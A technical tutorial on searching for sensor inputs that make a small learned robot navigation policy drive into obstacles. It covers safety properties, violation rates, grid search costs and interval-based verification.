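# Black-box search for inputs that make a learned navigation policy collide

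## Learned navigation policies and what a tester can see of them

A learned navigation policy is a neural network that steers a robot. It repeatedly converts sensor readings into movement commands until the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time. A training program, rather than an engineer, produces the steering rules by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The trained policy often drives very well, but in a few situations it may still move straight into an obstacle that its sensors have measured correctly. To find those situations with black-box search, a tester feeds the network many readings that its sensors could produce, looks only at its outputs, and stops when a reading makes it drive into something.

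Many of these policies do *mapless* navigation, in which the robot has no floor plan and must reach a goal using only what it can measure from where it stands. The main sensor is usually a lidar, which sends out laser beams and measures the distance to the nearest object along each one. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a typical current version of the task, in which the policy receives the lidar distances, the robot's speed, and the distance and direction of the goal, and returns a forward speed and a turning speed.

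At each step, the policy receives a vector of numbers, called the *observation* or input, and maps it to an *action*. The action changes the *environment state*, which is the true situation of the robot and everything around it. Then the lidar measures again and the next step begins. The observation contains only part of the environment state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) write that a state *s* gives rise to an observation *x*, and the policy picks its action from *x* alone. Two different rooms can therefore produce the same observation, and a policy with no memory and no randomness will take the same action in both.

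### The TurtleBot policy

The running example is a policy small enough to describe completely. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained it for the TurtleBot 3, a research robot about 14 by 18 centimetres across and 19 centimetres tall. The policy's first seven inputs are distances measured by lidar beams, which are spread 30 degrees apart across the half circle in front of the robot and reach one metre. The eighth input is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the goal, and the ninth is the distance to the goal. All nine lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means one metre for a lidar beam and a full turn for the angle.

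The nine numbers pass through two layers of 16 neurons each. Each of these neurons multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three output neurons then each compute the score of one action, FORWARD, LEFT or RIGHT, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. FORWARD moves it 5 centimetres, while LEFT and RIGHT turn it 30 degrees on the spot. The policy has 483 adjustable numbers in total. An earlier design had 64 neurons per layer, but Amir and colleagues found that 16 gave similar accuracy and made the network quicker to verify.

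Suppose an obstacle stands half a metre straight ahead and everything else is clear. The lidar part of the observation is then (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1), from left to right. If the policy picks FORWARD, the middle number drops to 0.45. If it picks RIGHT, the whole row shifts one place to the left, because the turning angle equals the spacing of the beams. The obstacle moves to the third position, and only the rightmost reading is new. The lidar gives no information about the space between beams. Half a metre out, neighbouring beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so a table leg can stand between two of them without changing any of the observation's nine numbers.

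Newer policies take far more inputs. The memoryless policy in *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) receives three successive scans of 1,200 lidar rays, or 3,600 distances per step, and outputs continuous velocities of up to 3 metres per second. Search effort measured on a nine-input policy will not predict the effort needed for one this large. The small policy is still useful because exact methods can usually settle within seconds whether it ever breaks a simple one-step rule, which gives a standard for judging a black-box search.

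### Training, and what a success rate measures

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by way of a reward. The network starts with random weights, drives around in simulated rooms, and receives a number after every step. Amir and colleagues used

r(t) = 3 · (d(t−1) − d(t)) − 0.001,

where d(t) is the distance to the goal at step t. Getting closer pays, and every step costs a little. Reaching the goal adds 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracts 1. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the expected sum of these rewards rises, with each reward counting 1% less than the one before it.

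That sum is an average over runs, so rare failures barely affect it. If a policy collides in one run out of 10,000, eliminating those collisions would raise the average by only about a ten-thousandth of the reward lost in a collision, which is too small a difference to detect amid the noise of training. A batch of 1,000 ordinary test runs will also miss the fault about nine times out of ten. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress a feedback effect in which a policy's actions determine the observations it receives. A policy that normally keeps well away from walls will hardly ever receive the readings of a robot about to touch one, in training or in testing, so it will not have learned what to do there.

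Amir and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms and kept the 780 that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. They had no reason to prefer one policy over another based on success rate, but they later found large differences in safety.

A policy's success rate also depends on the environments in which it is tested. Jestel and colleagues trained one policy on open maps with scattered obstacles. It reached the goal on 99.5% of new maps of the same kind but on only 3.3% of mazes, and it crashed in the rest of the mazes. A tester who had seen only the first result would have had no warning of the second. However, mazes differ greatly from the training maps, so the maze result does not estimate how often isolated bad inputs occur in familiar environments.

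### Levels of access

What a tester can do about this depends on how much of the system is open to inspection.

| Access | What the tester supplies | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action only | an observation | the chosen action |
| Action scores | an observation | one score for each action |
| Rollouts in a simulator | a starting scene | the robot's path, and whether it collided |
| Full weights | an observation | every intermediate number in the network, and exact derivatives |

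The first three rows are *black-box access*, in which the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot read the weights or compute gradients from them. The last row is *white-box access*.

A tester can learn much more from a policy's scores than from its actions alone, because the scores reveal near misses. A policy that scores LEFT only slightly above FORWARD is close to a mistake, but the action alone doesn't show this. Scores can only be compared within one policy. Amir and colleagues sampled the gap between the best and second-best scores and found that its 75th percentile was 0.042 for policies from one training algorithm and 4.821 for policies from another.

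Rollout access does not necessarily include the first two rows. If the controller runs only inside a simulated robot, the tester can move the obstacles and the goal but cannot directly set the controller's nine input numbers.

Sealed controllers are common for commercial reasons. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision-avoidance system in a simulation assembled from separate component models. Suppliers can provide such components as compiled machine code, which runs normally but hides the algorithm to protect their intellectual property. The tester connects the components' inputs and outputs and may never learn any component's internal state.

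*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "black box" more broadly, for any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. This includes networks with millions or billions of parameters, even when their weights are available, because methods that analyse the weights generally cannot handle networks that large. The TurtleBot policy has only 483 parameters and its makers have published it, so anyone can test it at every level in the table and compare the results.

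### Queries and rollouts

A *query* is one evaluation of the policy on one observation. For the TurtleBot policy, a query takes 448 multiplications, which any laptop can do in a tiny fraction of a second. A *rollout* is one run of the policy over many steps, simulated or real. In the set-up of Jestel and colleagues, a rollout lasts at most 512 steps of a tenth of a second each. A full-length simulated rollout therefore contains 512 queries, on observations that the tester did not choose, plus 512 simulated lidar scans and 512 updates of the robot's position. On a physical robot, it would take 51 seconds, and somebody would have to reset the scene afterwards.

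The number of trials is therefore a poor measure of how much compute a search uses. A hundred full-length rollouts of this kind require 51,200 queries, plus the physics simulation, so they use more compute than a search that makes 10,000 queries directly.

A query can show that the policy picks FORWARD when the middle beam reads 15 centimetres, but not whether the robot would ever get into that position or what would happen next. Marzari and colleagues similarly distinguish step-wise methods, which examine a single decision, from multi-step methods, which follow the robot and its surroundings over time.

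### What a gradient is

The margin is the TurtleBot policy's score for FORWARD minus its score for LEFT. The margin's slope for one input is its change when that input is raised very slightly and the other eight are held still, divided by the size of the increase. The nine slopes at an observation make up the *gradient* of the margin there. If the slope for the middle beam is −2, raising that reading by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.02. The sign of each slope shows which way to move that input to make FORWARD gain on LEFT, and the sizes show which inputs matter most at that point.

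A tester who has the weights can compute all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many inputs there are. A tester who sees only the scores can estimate the slopes by nudging each input in turn, which takes ten queries for nine inputs and 3,601 for 3,600. This method fails for a tester who sees only actions, because a tiny nudge almost always leaves the action unchanged and so every slope comes out as zero.

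All this concerns a single decision. The gradient of a whole rollout is harder to get, even for someone who has every weight. Write one full step of the robot and its surroundings as s(t+1) = Φ(s(t)), with the policy's decision included in Φ. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, set out how derivatives pass through such a chain. The effect of the starting state on the final one is a product,

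A(T−1) · A(T−2) · … · A(0),

in which A(t) is the table of slopes of Φ at step t. Every factor involves the simulator's physics as well as the network. If the simulator cannot supply its part, the product is unavailable.

*CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most popular robotics simulators, a group that includes MuJoCo, Isaac Lab and PyBullet, have no built-in support for automatic differentiation. There are exceptions, such as MJX, a rewritten version of MuJoCo, but even their derivatives may be of little use for finding collisions. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), the sudden jumps at contact produce wrong gradients, and contact gradients are zero when the objects do not touch. So if a robot passes a post with 10 centimetres to spare, the contact forces give no information about where to put the post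 next time. Measuring the closest approach instead solves that problem, but the TurtleBot's three discrete actions remain an obstacle, because a small shift of the post either leaves the sequence of actions unchanged or replaces a 5-centimetre step with a 30-degree turn.

### Where the idea came from

The search for inputs that break a neural network began with image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object. Such pictures became known as adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to policies that play four Atari video games. They shifted each pixel up or down by a tiny fixed amount, according to the sign of its slope. In many cases a shift of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the policy's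 game score by half or more. Some of the policies always took the top-scoring action, which makes the slope zero, so Huang and colleagues turned the action scores into probabilities and differentiated those. They also tried the attack without the target's weights, by computing the changes on a separately trained policy for the same game. This did less damage, but the damage was still substantial for most games.

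Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with first showing the weakness in policies. They review later work, including attacks that estimate gradients from queries, attacks that need only the chosen action, and networks trained to mislead other networks. Such attacks on observations usually start from a real observation and change it only slightly. A search for collisions can try any reading within the sensors' range, but someone must first decide which readings count and which actions are wrong for them.

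## Which inputs are admissible and which actions are unsafe

The tester settles both matters by writing down two conditions. P states which inputs the search may try, and Q states which outputs are unsafe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, combine them with the policy N into one problem:

find an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true.

Q describes the bad outcome, so every solution x is a fault. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for one *falsification*. The search can find a fault, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A verification tool works on the same problem and usually returns SAT if a solution exists and UNSAT if none does.

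One solution does not tell the tester whether faults are rare or everywhere. For that purpose Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *violation rate*:

violation rate = volume of the inputs that satisfy P(x) and Q(N(x)) ÷ volume of the inputs that satisfy P(x).

If the inputs lie on a grid, we can count the points that violate the rule instead of measuring volume. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 grid points, 8,951 (87.7%) violate the rule.

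An invented policy shows where such a number comes from. It receives only the distance d to an obstacle straight ahead and the distance g to the goal, and its FORWARD score exceeds its turning score by

m = d + 0.5g − 0.6.

The policy outputs FORWARD whenever m is positive, so a distant goal can outweigh a near obstacle. Let P allow d from 0.135 to 0.185 and g from 0.2 to 1, and let Q be true when the policy outputs FORWARD. The input d = 0.18, g = 0.95 is a solution because it gives m = 0.055. The policy outputs FORWARD wherever g is greater than 1.2 − 2d. That region has an area of 0.006 and the admissible rectangle has an area of 0.04, so the violation rate is 15%.

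Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action. This is correct if inputs are drawn uniformly from P, but a moving robot's inputs are not. The rate measures what fraction of the admissible set is unsafe, not how often the robot encounters those inputs. A rate of exactly zero is more informative. The scores of a network like the TurtleBot's change continuously with the inputs, so if FORWARD has strictly the highest score at one input inside the box, it also does at all sufficiently close inputs. Any such fault therefore occupies some volume, possibly a tiny one, and makes the rate greater than zero.

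### The TurtleBot's collision rules

Amir and colleagues wrote three collision rules for the TurtleBot. FORWARD is the unsafe action in all of them, because LEFT and RIGHT turn the robot on the spot. The rules differ only in which beam detects the obstacle.

| Input | Forward collision | Left collision | Right collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam 30° to the left | 0.2 to 1 | **0.135 to 0.185** | 0.2 to 1 |
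| Middle beam | **0.135 to 0.185** | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Beam 30° to the right | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | **0.135 to 0.185** |
| Other four beams | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Goal angle | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Goal distance | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

The lower bound of 0.135 metres comes from the size of the robot. The lidar sits at the robot's centre, so the body keeps obstacles at a distance from it. The body measures 13.8 by 17.8 centimetres, which puts its corners about 11 centimetres from the centre, so the bound leaves about 2 centimetres to spare.

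The upper bound of 0.185 is, according to Amir and colleagues, the shortest distance from an obstacle at which the robot can move forward and still turn without colliding. A forward step covers 5 centimetres, so a robot that starts 18.5 centimetres away ends 13.5 centimetres away, where its corners can still swing past the obstacle. A robot that starts closer may not have room to turn after the step, and Amir and colleagues say it will collide within two steps.

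The other six beams must read at least 0.2, which guarantees enough space for every action. This restricts the search to cases where the policy has an obviously better option than driving forward. The goal must also be at least 0.2 away, to exclude trivial cases where the robot is one step from finishing. The goal angle is unrestricted.

The left and right rules are needed because the robot's body can also hit an obstacle 30 degrees off to one side. At the far end of the interval, 18.5 centimetres away, a thin post on that beam stands 9.25 centimetres to the side of the robot's centre line. Half the robot's width is at most 8.9 centimetres, so a robot driving perfectly straight would clear the post by a few millimetres, but the rule still counts the move as a collision.

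The forward rule's box has a volume of 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1% of the cube in which all nine inputs run from 0 to 1, so a 10% violation rate on this rule corresponds to about 0.1% of the cube. Violation rates for two policies are comparable only if both rates use the same P.

The bounds depend on the robot. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, tested a TurtleBot3 with 11 beams that chooses from a short list of driving and turning speeds. They measured the distance it needs to turn away from an obstacle at top speed as 0.05 on their normalised scale. Their rule for moving forward applies when the middle beam reads between 0 and 0.05 and, importantly, lets every other beam take any value between 0 and 1.

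### A whole range or a small ball

The collision rules admit every combination of readings within wide intervals. Much of the work on adversarial examples instead starts from one observed input x and admits only its close neighbours, a set known as a *ball*. If each reading may change by at most ε, then P contains the inputs z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Q also changes, and is true when the action at z differs from the action at x. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in this form.

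A search over a range of inputs tests whether the policy ever breaks the rule, while a search within a small ball around one input tests whether a slight change in the readings, caused by sensor error or an attacker, would change what the robot does. The same software can handle both. For example, *Learning to Split* (2025) evaluates a verification method on range rules for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and on balls around individual inputs to that system.

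For the invented policy, the ball search and the range search can disagree about the same input. Suppose the observed input is d = 0.18, g = 0.95 and each reading can move by up to 0.02. FORWARD leads by 0.055 at the centre of this ball and by at least 0.025 everywhere in it. The ball search tests only whether the action changes, so it finds no violation. The range search counts the centre as a fault because the policy is driving at an obstacle 18 centimetres away.

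The ball search can also report a changed action when neither action breaks the rule. At d = 0.30 and g = 0.62, the lead is 0.01, and lowering both readings by 0.02 makes it −0.02, which changes the action. The rule allows both actions because there are 30 centimetres of free space.

Balls also cover very little of the input range. With nine inputs and ε = 0.02, one ball has a volume of 0.04⁹, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. A million of them without overlap would fill at most 0.0025% of the forward rule's box. Checking the neighbourhood of every observation from a long test drive therefore cannot replace searching the range. It is the right check for a noisy or compromised lidar, and ε should then match the known size of the error.

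The size of P and the type of Q can be chosen separately. In the grid world of Corsi and colleagues, the robot knows which cell it is in, but its position reading can be off by up to half a cell in each direction. They set the admissible range for position to exactly that error, so it fills one cell, and kept an absolute rule that the robot must never move towards a detected obstacle. This avoids passing a policy that is stable but wrong, because the check compares each action with the rule and not with the policy's own earlier answer.

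### How far ahead FORWARD must be

The TurtleBot moves if FORWARD leads by any amount, but testers often count a violation only if the lead is at least γ, called the *margin* or slack. In the invented policy, γ = 0.02 lowers the measured violation rate from 15% to 10%, γ = 0.05 lowers it to 3%, and γ = 0.085 lowers it to zero, although the policy's behaviour doesn't change.

Because scores from different training algorithms have very different scales, Amir and colleagues set γ separately for each algorithm, at the 75th percentile of its sampled score gaps (0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO). An input counted as a violation only if FORWARD outscored every other action by a wider margin than the top action had in three quarters of the sampled decisions.

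That is a demanding standard. If a PPO-trained policy scores FORWARD 4 points above both turns with an obstacle 15 centimetres ahead, the robot drives forward, but the input does not count as a violation. The number of policies that Amir and colleagues found in breach is therefore a lower bound on the number that break the plain rule, and an UNSAT result in their tables rules out only clear-cut violations.

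There is a reasonable case for requiring some margin, since a very narrow win may vanish with a rounding difference or a millimetre of sensor noise, and a tester may not want to spend time on it. But the effect of a fixed γ depends on the scale of the policy's outputs, even within one algorithm. Doubling every weight and constant in the output layer doubles all the gaps without changing any action, so the same γ can pass one policy and fail another that behaves identically. When the question is whether the robot will move forward, γ should be zero or barely above rounding error.

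### Collisions that the rules miss

None of the three rules applies when the TurtleBot is about to drive squarely into a flat wall 15 centimetres ahead. At that distance, the middle beam reads 0.15 and its two neighbours read 0.15 ÷ cos 30°, or 0.173. The forward rule requires both neighbours to be at least 0.2, and the left and right rules require the middle beam to be at least 0.2.

The gap in the rules is large enough to allow a collision. A robot that starts 20 centimetres from the wall and chooses FORWARD three times ends with its body overlapping the wall. Its middle beam reads 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 at the three decisions, and no rule applies to any of them. The forward rule covers flat walls between 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres away, but a robot moving in 5-centimetre steps can skip that range.

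This gap arises because the published rule requires the other beams to be clear. Turning on the spot never moves the robot into the wall, so FORWARD is a mistake here however little room there is at the sides. The rule therefore leaves out 37% of the volume in which the middle beam is short. Letting the other six beams go down to 0.135 would close the gap. Marchesini and colleagues avoid it by leaving the side beams free.

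Even so, their hand-written rules missed cases. They logged how many rules applied each time the robot did something unsafe in training, and the average was below one, so some unsafe actions fell under no rule. To cover these, they generated a new rule when the action occurred, with a small box of fixed size around the observation as P and the robot's action as the one to avoid.

A set of rules can be complete if the world is simple enough. In the grid world of Corsi and colleagues, the outcome of every move is certain and the sensors detect every adjacent obstacle, so a policy with a violation rate of zero cannot collide. They don't claim this for their navigation robot, whose sensors cover only part of its surroundings. A table leg can stand between two lidar beams, for example, and no rule about observations can cover an obstacle that the sensors miss.

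### When the action is a speed

Many newer policies output a forward speed and a turning speed instead of choosing from a list, so there is no highest-scoring action to check. Corsi and colleagues address this with a rule that confines an output to an interval, such as a forward speed below some limit, which the tester must then justify.

Suppose the obstacle is 10 centimetres from the front of the robot and the policy makes a decision every tenth of a second. Any speed above 1 metre per second reaches the obstacle before the next decision. If the robot needs distance to brake, at 2 metres per second squared for example, the limit v has to satisfy

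0.1v + v²/4 = 0.1,

which gives about 0.46 metres per second. The same policy could thus have many violations under one limit and none under the other, and both limits have a physical argument behind them. Turning complicates things further, since a robot that is swerving hard may miss an obstacle that it would hit at the same speed in a straight line. A rule on forward speed alone will count that as unsafe.

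A graded score makes the cut-off less abrupt. Manganaris and colleagues describe Signal Temporal Logic, a language for rules about measured quantities over time, in which each basic statement compares a quantity with a threshold. Evaluating a rule gives true or false, and also a number for how far the robot is within or outside the rule. If the speed limit is 0.46, for example, a speed of 0.47 is a marginal breach and 2.0 is a gross one. This number serves the same purpose as the margin γ, but it can be in metres per second, so it means the same for every policy.

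### Inputs that no room would produce

A box bounds each input separately, but the shapes of real obstacles make the inputs depend on one another. A search over the box may therefore return a reading that no real place could produce, and a violation at such a reading is arguably of no interest.

Amir and colleagues reply that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles and hence any sensor reading. They also checked their findings on a physical robot. Their claim is true for seven beams. Neighbouring beams are 7 centimetres apart at the closest admissible distance, so a tester could produce any lidar vector in the box by standing a thin post on each beam. But a building without thin posts may not produce every such reading. For example, an obstacle with a flat front at 15 centimetres, facing the robot and centred on the middle beam, must be less than 17.3 centimetres wide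 to leave both neighbouring beams clear, so a large crate in that position would block them.

The reply fails for dense lidar. The policy of Jestel and colleagues receives 1,200 rays per scan. Even if these span a full circle, neighbouring rays are only 0.3 degrees apart, or about 5 millimetres at one metre, so almost any solid object covers several of them. A search that picks each ray's value independently will produce scans that could only come from many tiny objects suspended around the robot.

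One option is to constrain the inputs more tightly. Corsi and colleagues allow P to be a polytope, a set defined by several linear inequalities, so a tester could require neighbouring readings to differ by no more than a fixed amount. Using narrower intervals is simpler. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives an example with five beams, in which the middle one reads 0 to 0.05, its neighbours 0.03 to 0.08 and the outermost two 0.95 to 1. These intervals describe something broad and close in front, with open space on either side. They exclude corners, posts and corridors, each of which would need its own rule.

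The alternative is to generate inputs from simulated scenes. The search varies the positions of walls and obstacles, and the simulator computes the resulting readings. A single straight wall takes two numbers, its distance and its angle, however many rays the lidar has. This suits black-box search, which needs inputs to try but no formula for the set they come from. But every query then includes a simulated scan, and the search can find only faults that occur in the chosen kinds of scenes. The violation rate also becomes a share of scenes instead of readings.

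Marzari and colleagues also take their rules from simulation. Each time the robot collides in training, their program takes the observation just before the collision, puts a small interval below each reading, and records the action as unsafe within those intervals. It then merges similar rules by keeping the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each input. The starting observations are realistic because they come from the simulation, but merging reintroduces unrealistic inputs on a smaller scale, because the merged box includes combinations of readings from the two situations that never occurred together.

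In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much unrealistic inputs distort the rate in a related case. Their navigation policies have a memory, and the unrealistic inputs are memory contents that no actual drive would produce. They trained a classifier on memories recorded during training and used it to discard implausible ones.

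| Grid | Violation rate, all memories | Violation rate, plausible memories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

On the smallest grid, the possible memories could also be determined exactly, which gave a rate of 1.44% and confirmed that the classifier worked. The unfiltered rate was too high by a factor of 17 on one grid but only 1.6 on another, so no single correction factor would work for every grid. Excluding impossible memories still left violations in all three cases.

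If no lidar reading in the box causes a violation, then no realistic one does, so it doesn't matter that the box also includes unrealistic readings. If a search does find a violation, the tester should try to build a scene that produces the reading before calling it a danger. A learned filter is a riskier shortcut because it bases plausibility on what happened in training, where close encounters with walls may have been rare.

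## Exhaustive search and how its cost grows with the number of inputs

Once a tester has written down P and Q, the most direct search is to try every admissible input. A range such as 0.2 to 1 contains infinitely many values, so in practice the search covers a grid:

1. Choose a spacing for each input and list the values it gives, from one end of the interval to the other.
2. Form every combination that takes one value from each list.
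3. Query the policy on each combination.
4. Record every input at which the answer satisfies Q.

The program can step through the combinations like the digits of a mileage counter, so it doesn't have to store them. It needs to see only the action the policy chooses, so it works at the lowest level of access. No query depends on an earlier answer, so many computers can share the work.

The share of grid points that are violations is an estimate of the violation rate. For the invented policy with two inputs, a grid of two obstacle distances (0.135 and 0.185) and nine goal distances (0.2 to 1) has 18 points. Three of them are violations, which gives an estimate of 16.7%, close to the true rate of 15%.

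With k values for each of d inputs, the grid has kᵈ points. Every additional input multiplies the cost by k.

### The size of the TurtleBot grid

Under the forward-collision rule, a grid spacing of 0.1 gives 9 values for the goal distance, 9 for each of the six beams that must read clear, and 11 for the goal angle. The middle beam's interval is narrower than the spacing, so the grid uses its two ends, 0.135 and 0.185. The times below assume a million queries a second, which for this policy means 448 million multiplications a second, a modest rate for a modern computer.

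| Spacing | Grid points | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9⁷ × 11 × 2, about 105 million | under 2 minutes |
| 0.05 | 17⁷ × 21 × 2, about 17 billion | nearly 5 hours |
| 0.01 | 81⁷ × 101 × 6, about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | about 440 years |

The first two rows both use two values for the middle beam, and the last uses six.

Faster hardware helps only a little. Halving the spacing of all nine inputs multiplies the number of points by roughly 2⁹, or 512, so a machine a thousand times faster can search a grid only about 2.2 times finer in the same time.

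Even a coarse grid becomes impossible to search as the number of inputs grows. In their study of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues trained a navigation policy with 17 inputs, made up of 15 lidar readings and two numbers for the goal. Trying every combination of ten values per input takes 10¹⁷ queries, or about 3,200 years at a million queries per second. The policy of Jestel and colleagues takes in 3,600 distances per step. Even with only two values per distance, there are 2³⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 1,084 digits.

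### What a clean grid leaves open

A grid without violations shows that the policy is safe at the grid points. Between them it can do anything. Suppose FORWARD's lead over the better of the two turns depends only on the goal distance g:

lead = −1 + 40 × [max(0, g − 0.6) − 2 max(0, g − 0.65) + max(0, g − 0.7)].

One neuron can compute each "max", so three of the TurtleBot's 16 first-layer neurons can build this function. The lead is −1 except when g is between 0.6 and 0.7, where it rises to +1 and falls back. The network selects FORWARD when g is between 0.625 and 0.675, which is one sixteenth of the admissible range. A random draw would land in that interval one time in 16, but at a spacing of 0.1 all 105 million queries miss it, because the grid has no points between 0.6 and 0.7.

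Training is unlikely to produce a spike that fits neatly between grid points, but a tester who sees only the results at those points can't rule one out. A spacing of 0.05 would catch this spike at 0.65 but would miss a narrower one that fell between its points.

The objection does not apply if the inputs come in steps. If a sensor rounds to the nearest centimetre, a one-centimetre grid covers every reading it can return. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari and colleagues) assumes discrete inputs for its analysis, on the grounds that a computer stores only so many digits. The search is then finite but can still be infeasible. Searching the one-centimetre TurtleBot grid takes 440 years, and a one-millimetre grid has about 10²⁵ points.

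### When a grid is a proof

A grid can prove safety over a continuous range if the scores cannot change too quickly between its points. Let m(x) be FORWARD's score minus the higher of the two turning scores, so that a violation means m(x) > 0. Suppose the slope of m is limited, so that moving input i by δ changes m by at most Lᵢδ, where Lᵢ is known.

If the spacing of input i is hᵢ, every admissible x has a grid point z within hᵢ/2 of it in each input. Moving from z to x one input at a time gives

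m(x) ≤ m(z) + ½(L₁h₁ + L₂h₂ + … + L_d h_d).

Now suppose FORWARD trails by at least μ at every grid point, so m(z) ≤ −μ. Then m(x) cannot be positive anywhere in the box as long as

μ ≥ ½(L₁h₁ + L₂h₂ + … + L_d h_d).

The tester therefore compares the smallest margin on the grid with the most that the score could change between a grid point and the untested inputs around it. For the TurtleBot, suppose every slope limit is 2. At a spacing of 0.1, eight of the inputs can be up to 0.05 from the nearest grid value and the middle beam up to 0.025, for a total of 0.425. Multiplying this by the slope limit gives 0.85, so the grid search is a proof if FORWARD trails by at least 0.85 at every grid point.

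If the policy's smallest margin from a collision is only 0.1, the grid spacing has to fall to about 0.011. The grid then has 6 × 10¹⁵ points and takes around 190 years to search. Proving a policy safe this way therefore takes very long when its margin is small.

The search can use fewer points than this grid. Placing the points at the centres of the cells instead of the corners leaves the greatest distance to a grid point unchanged, but needs only 8⁷ × 10 × 1 points, or 21 million, a fifth as many. However, the search then no longer tests the ends of the intervals, where some policies perform worst. The spacing can also vary. With slope limits of 2, if FORWARD trails by 4 at one point, it also trails at every point within 0.22 of it in all nine inputs at once, so the search needs closely spaced points only where the scores are nearly equal.

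All of this requires access to the scores. A tester who sees only actions knows that FORWARD did not have the highest score at a grid point, but not how far below the highest it was, and so cannot complete the proof at any grid spacing.

### Why the slope limit usually needs the weights

A finite set of queries can give a lower bound on the maximum slope, but not an upper bound. If the lead changes by 0.3 when an input moves by 0.1, the slope reaches at least 3 somewhere in between, but it could be steeper elsewhere. In the spike example, every grid query returns −1, which suggests a slope of zero, while the true slope reaches 40.

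Knowing the size of the network doesn't help either, since larger weights give steeper slopes. Depth can make the slopes steeper still. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks with one input and layers four neurons wide in which small differences grow exponentially with depth, although each weight takes only a moderate number of digits to write down.

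A rough upper limit on the slope is easy to compute from the weights. The TurtleBot policy has 16 × 16 = 256 paths from one input to one score through its two hidden layers. Multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path and adding up the products gives the limit. If no weight is larger than 0.5, the slope of FORWARD's lead over either turn is at most 64. This limit is of little use, because at a spacing of 0.1 FORWARD would have to trail by 27 at every grid point to guarantee that it also trails between them. The true slopes are probably far smaller, because positive and negative paths cancel and inactive neurons contribute nothing.

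Finding a tight slope limit is hard even with full access to the network. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a proposed limit around a given input is co-NP-complete for networks of this type. An input where the output changes too much quickly shows that a limit is wrong, but no known method can always confirm a correct limit quickly. A supplier that keeps its weights secret could compute and publish a limit, but the tester would have to trust the calculation.

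### Splitting intervals instead of testing points

With white-box access, exhaustive search can also test whole boxes of inputs at once. Interval propagation starts with a lower and an upper bound for each input and computes bounds for every neuron in turn, ending with the scores. Corsi and colleagues illustrate it on a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output they bound in [−5, 9]. One pass through the network therefore proves that no input in the square gives an output above 10. It doesn't show whether the output is always below 5, because the interval extends past 5 but the true range may not.

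The interval is too wide because the method treats the neurons as if they varied independently. For example, in a network with one input g between 0 and 1, neuron A might compute max(0, 2g) and neuron B might compute max(0, 3g − 1), with FORWARD's lead equal to A − B − 1.1. A and B both lie between 0 and 2, so the upper bound on the lead is 2 − 0 − 1.1 = 0.9. But A equals 2 only when g is 1, and B equals 0 only when g is at most a third. No input gives both values, and the true maximum of the lead is −0.43.

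Splitting the range reduces the error:

| Range of g | Neuron A | Neuron B | FORWARD's lead | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −3.1 to 0.9 | undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1.6 to −0.1 | safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | −2.1 to 0.4 | undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.25 | −1.35 to −0.1 | safe |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.25 to 2 | −1.6 to −0.35 | safe |

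Five interval calculations prove that the policy does not select FORWARD for any value of g. Unlike the grid search, they also cover the values between the grid points.

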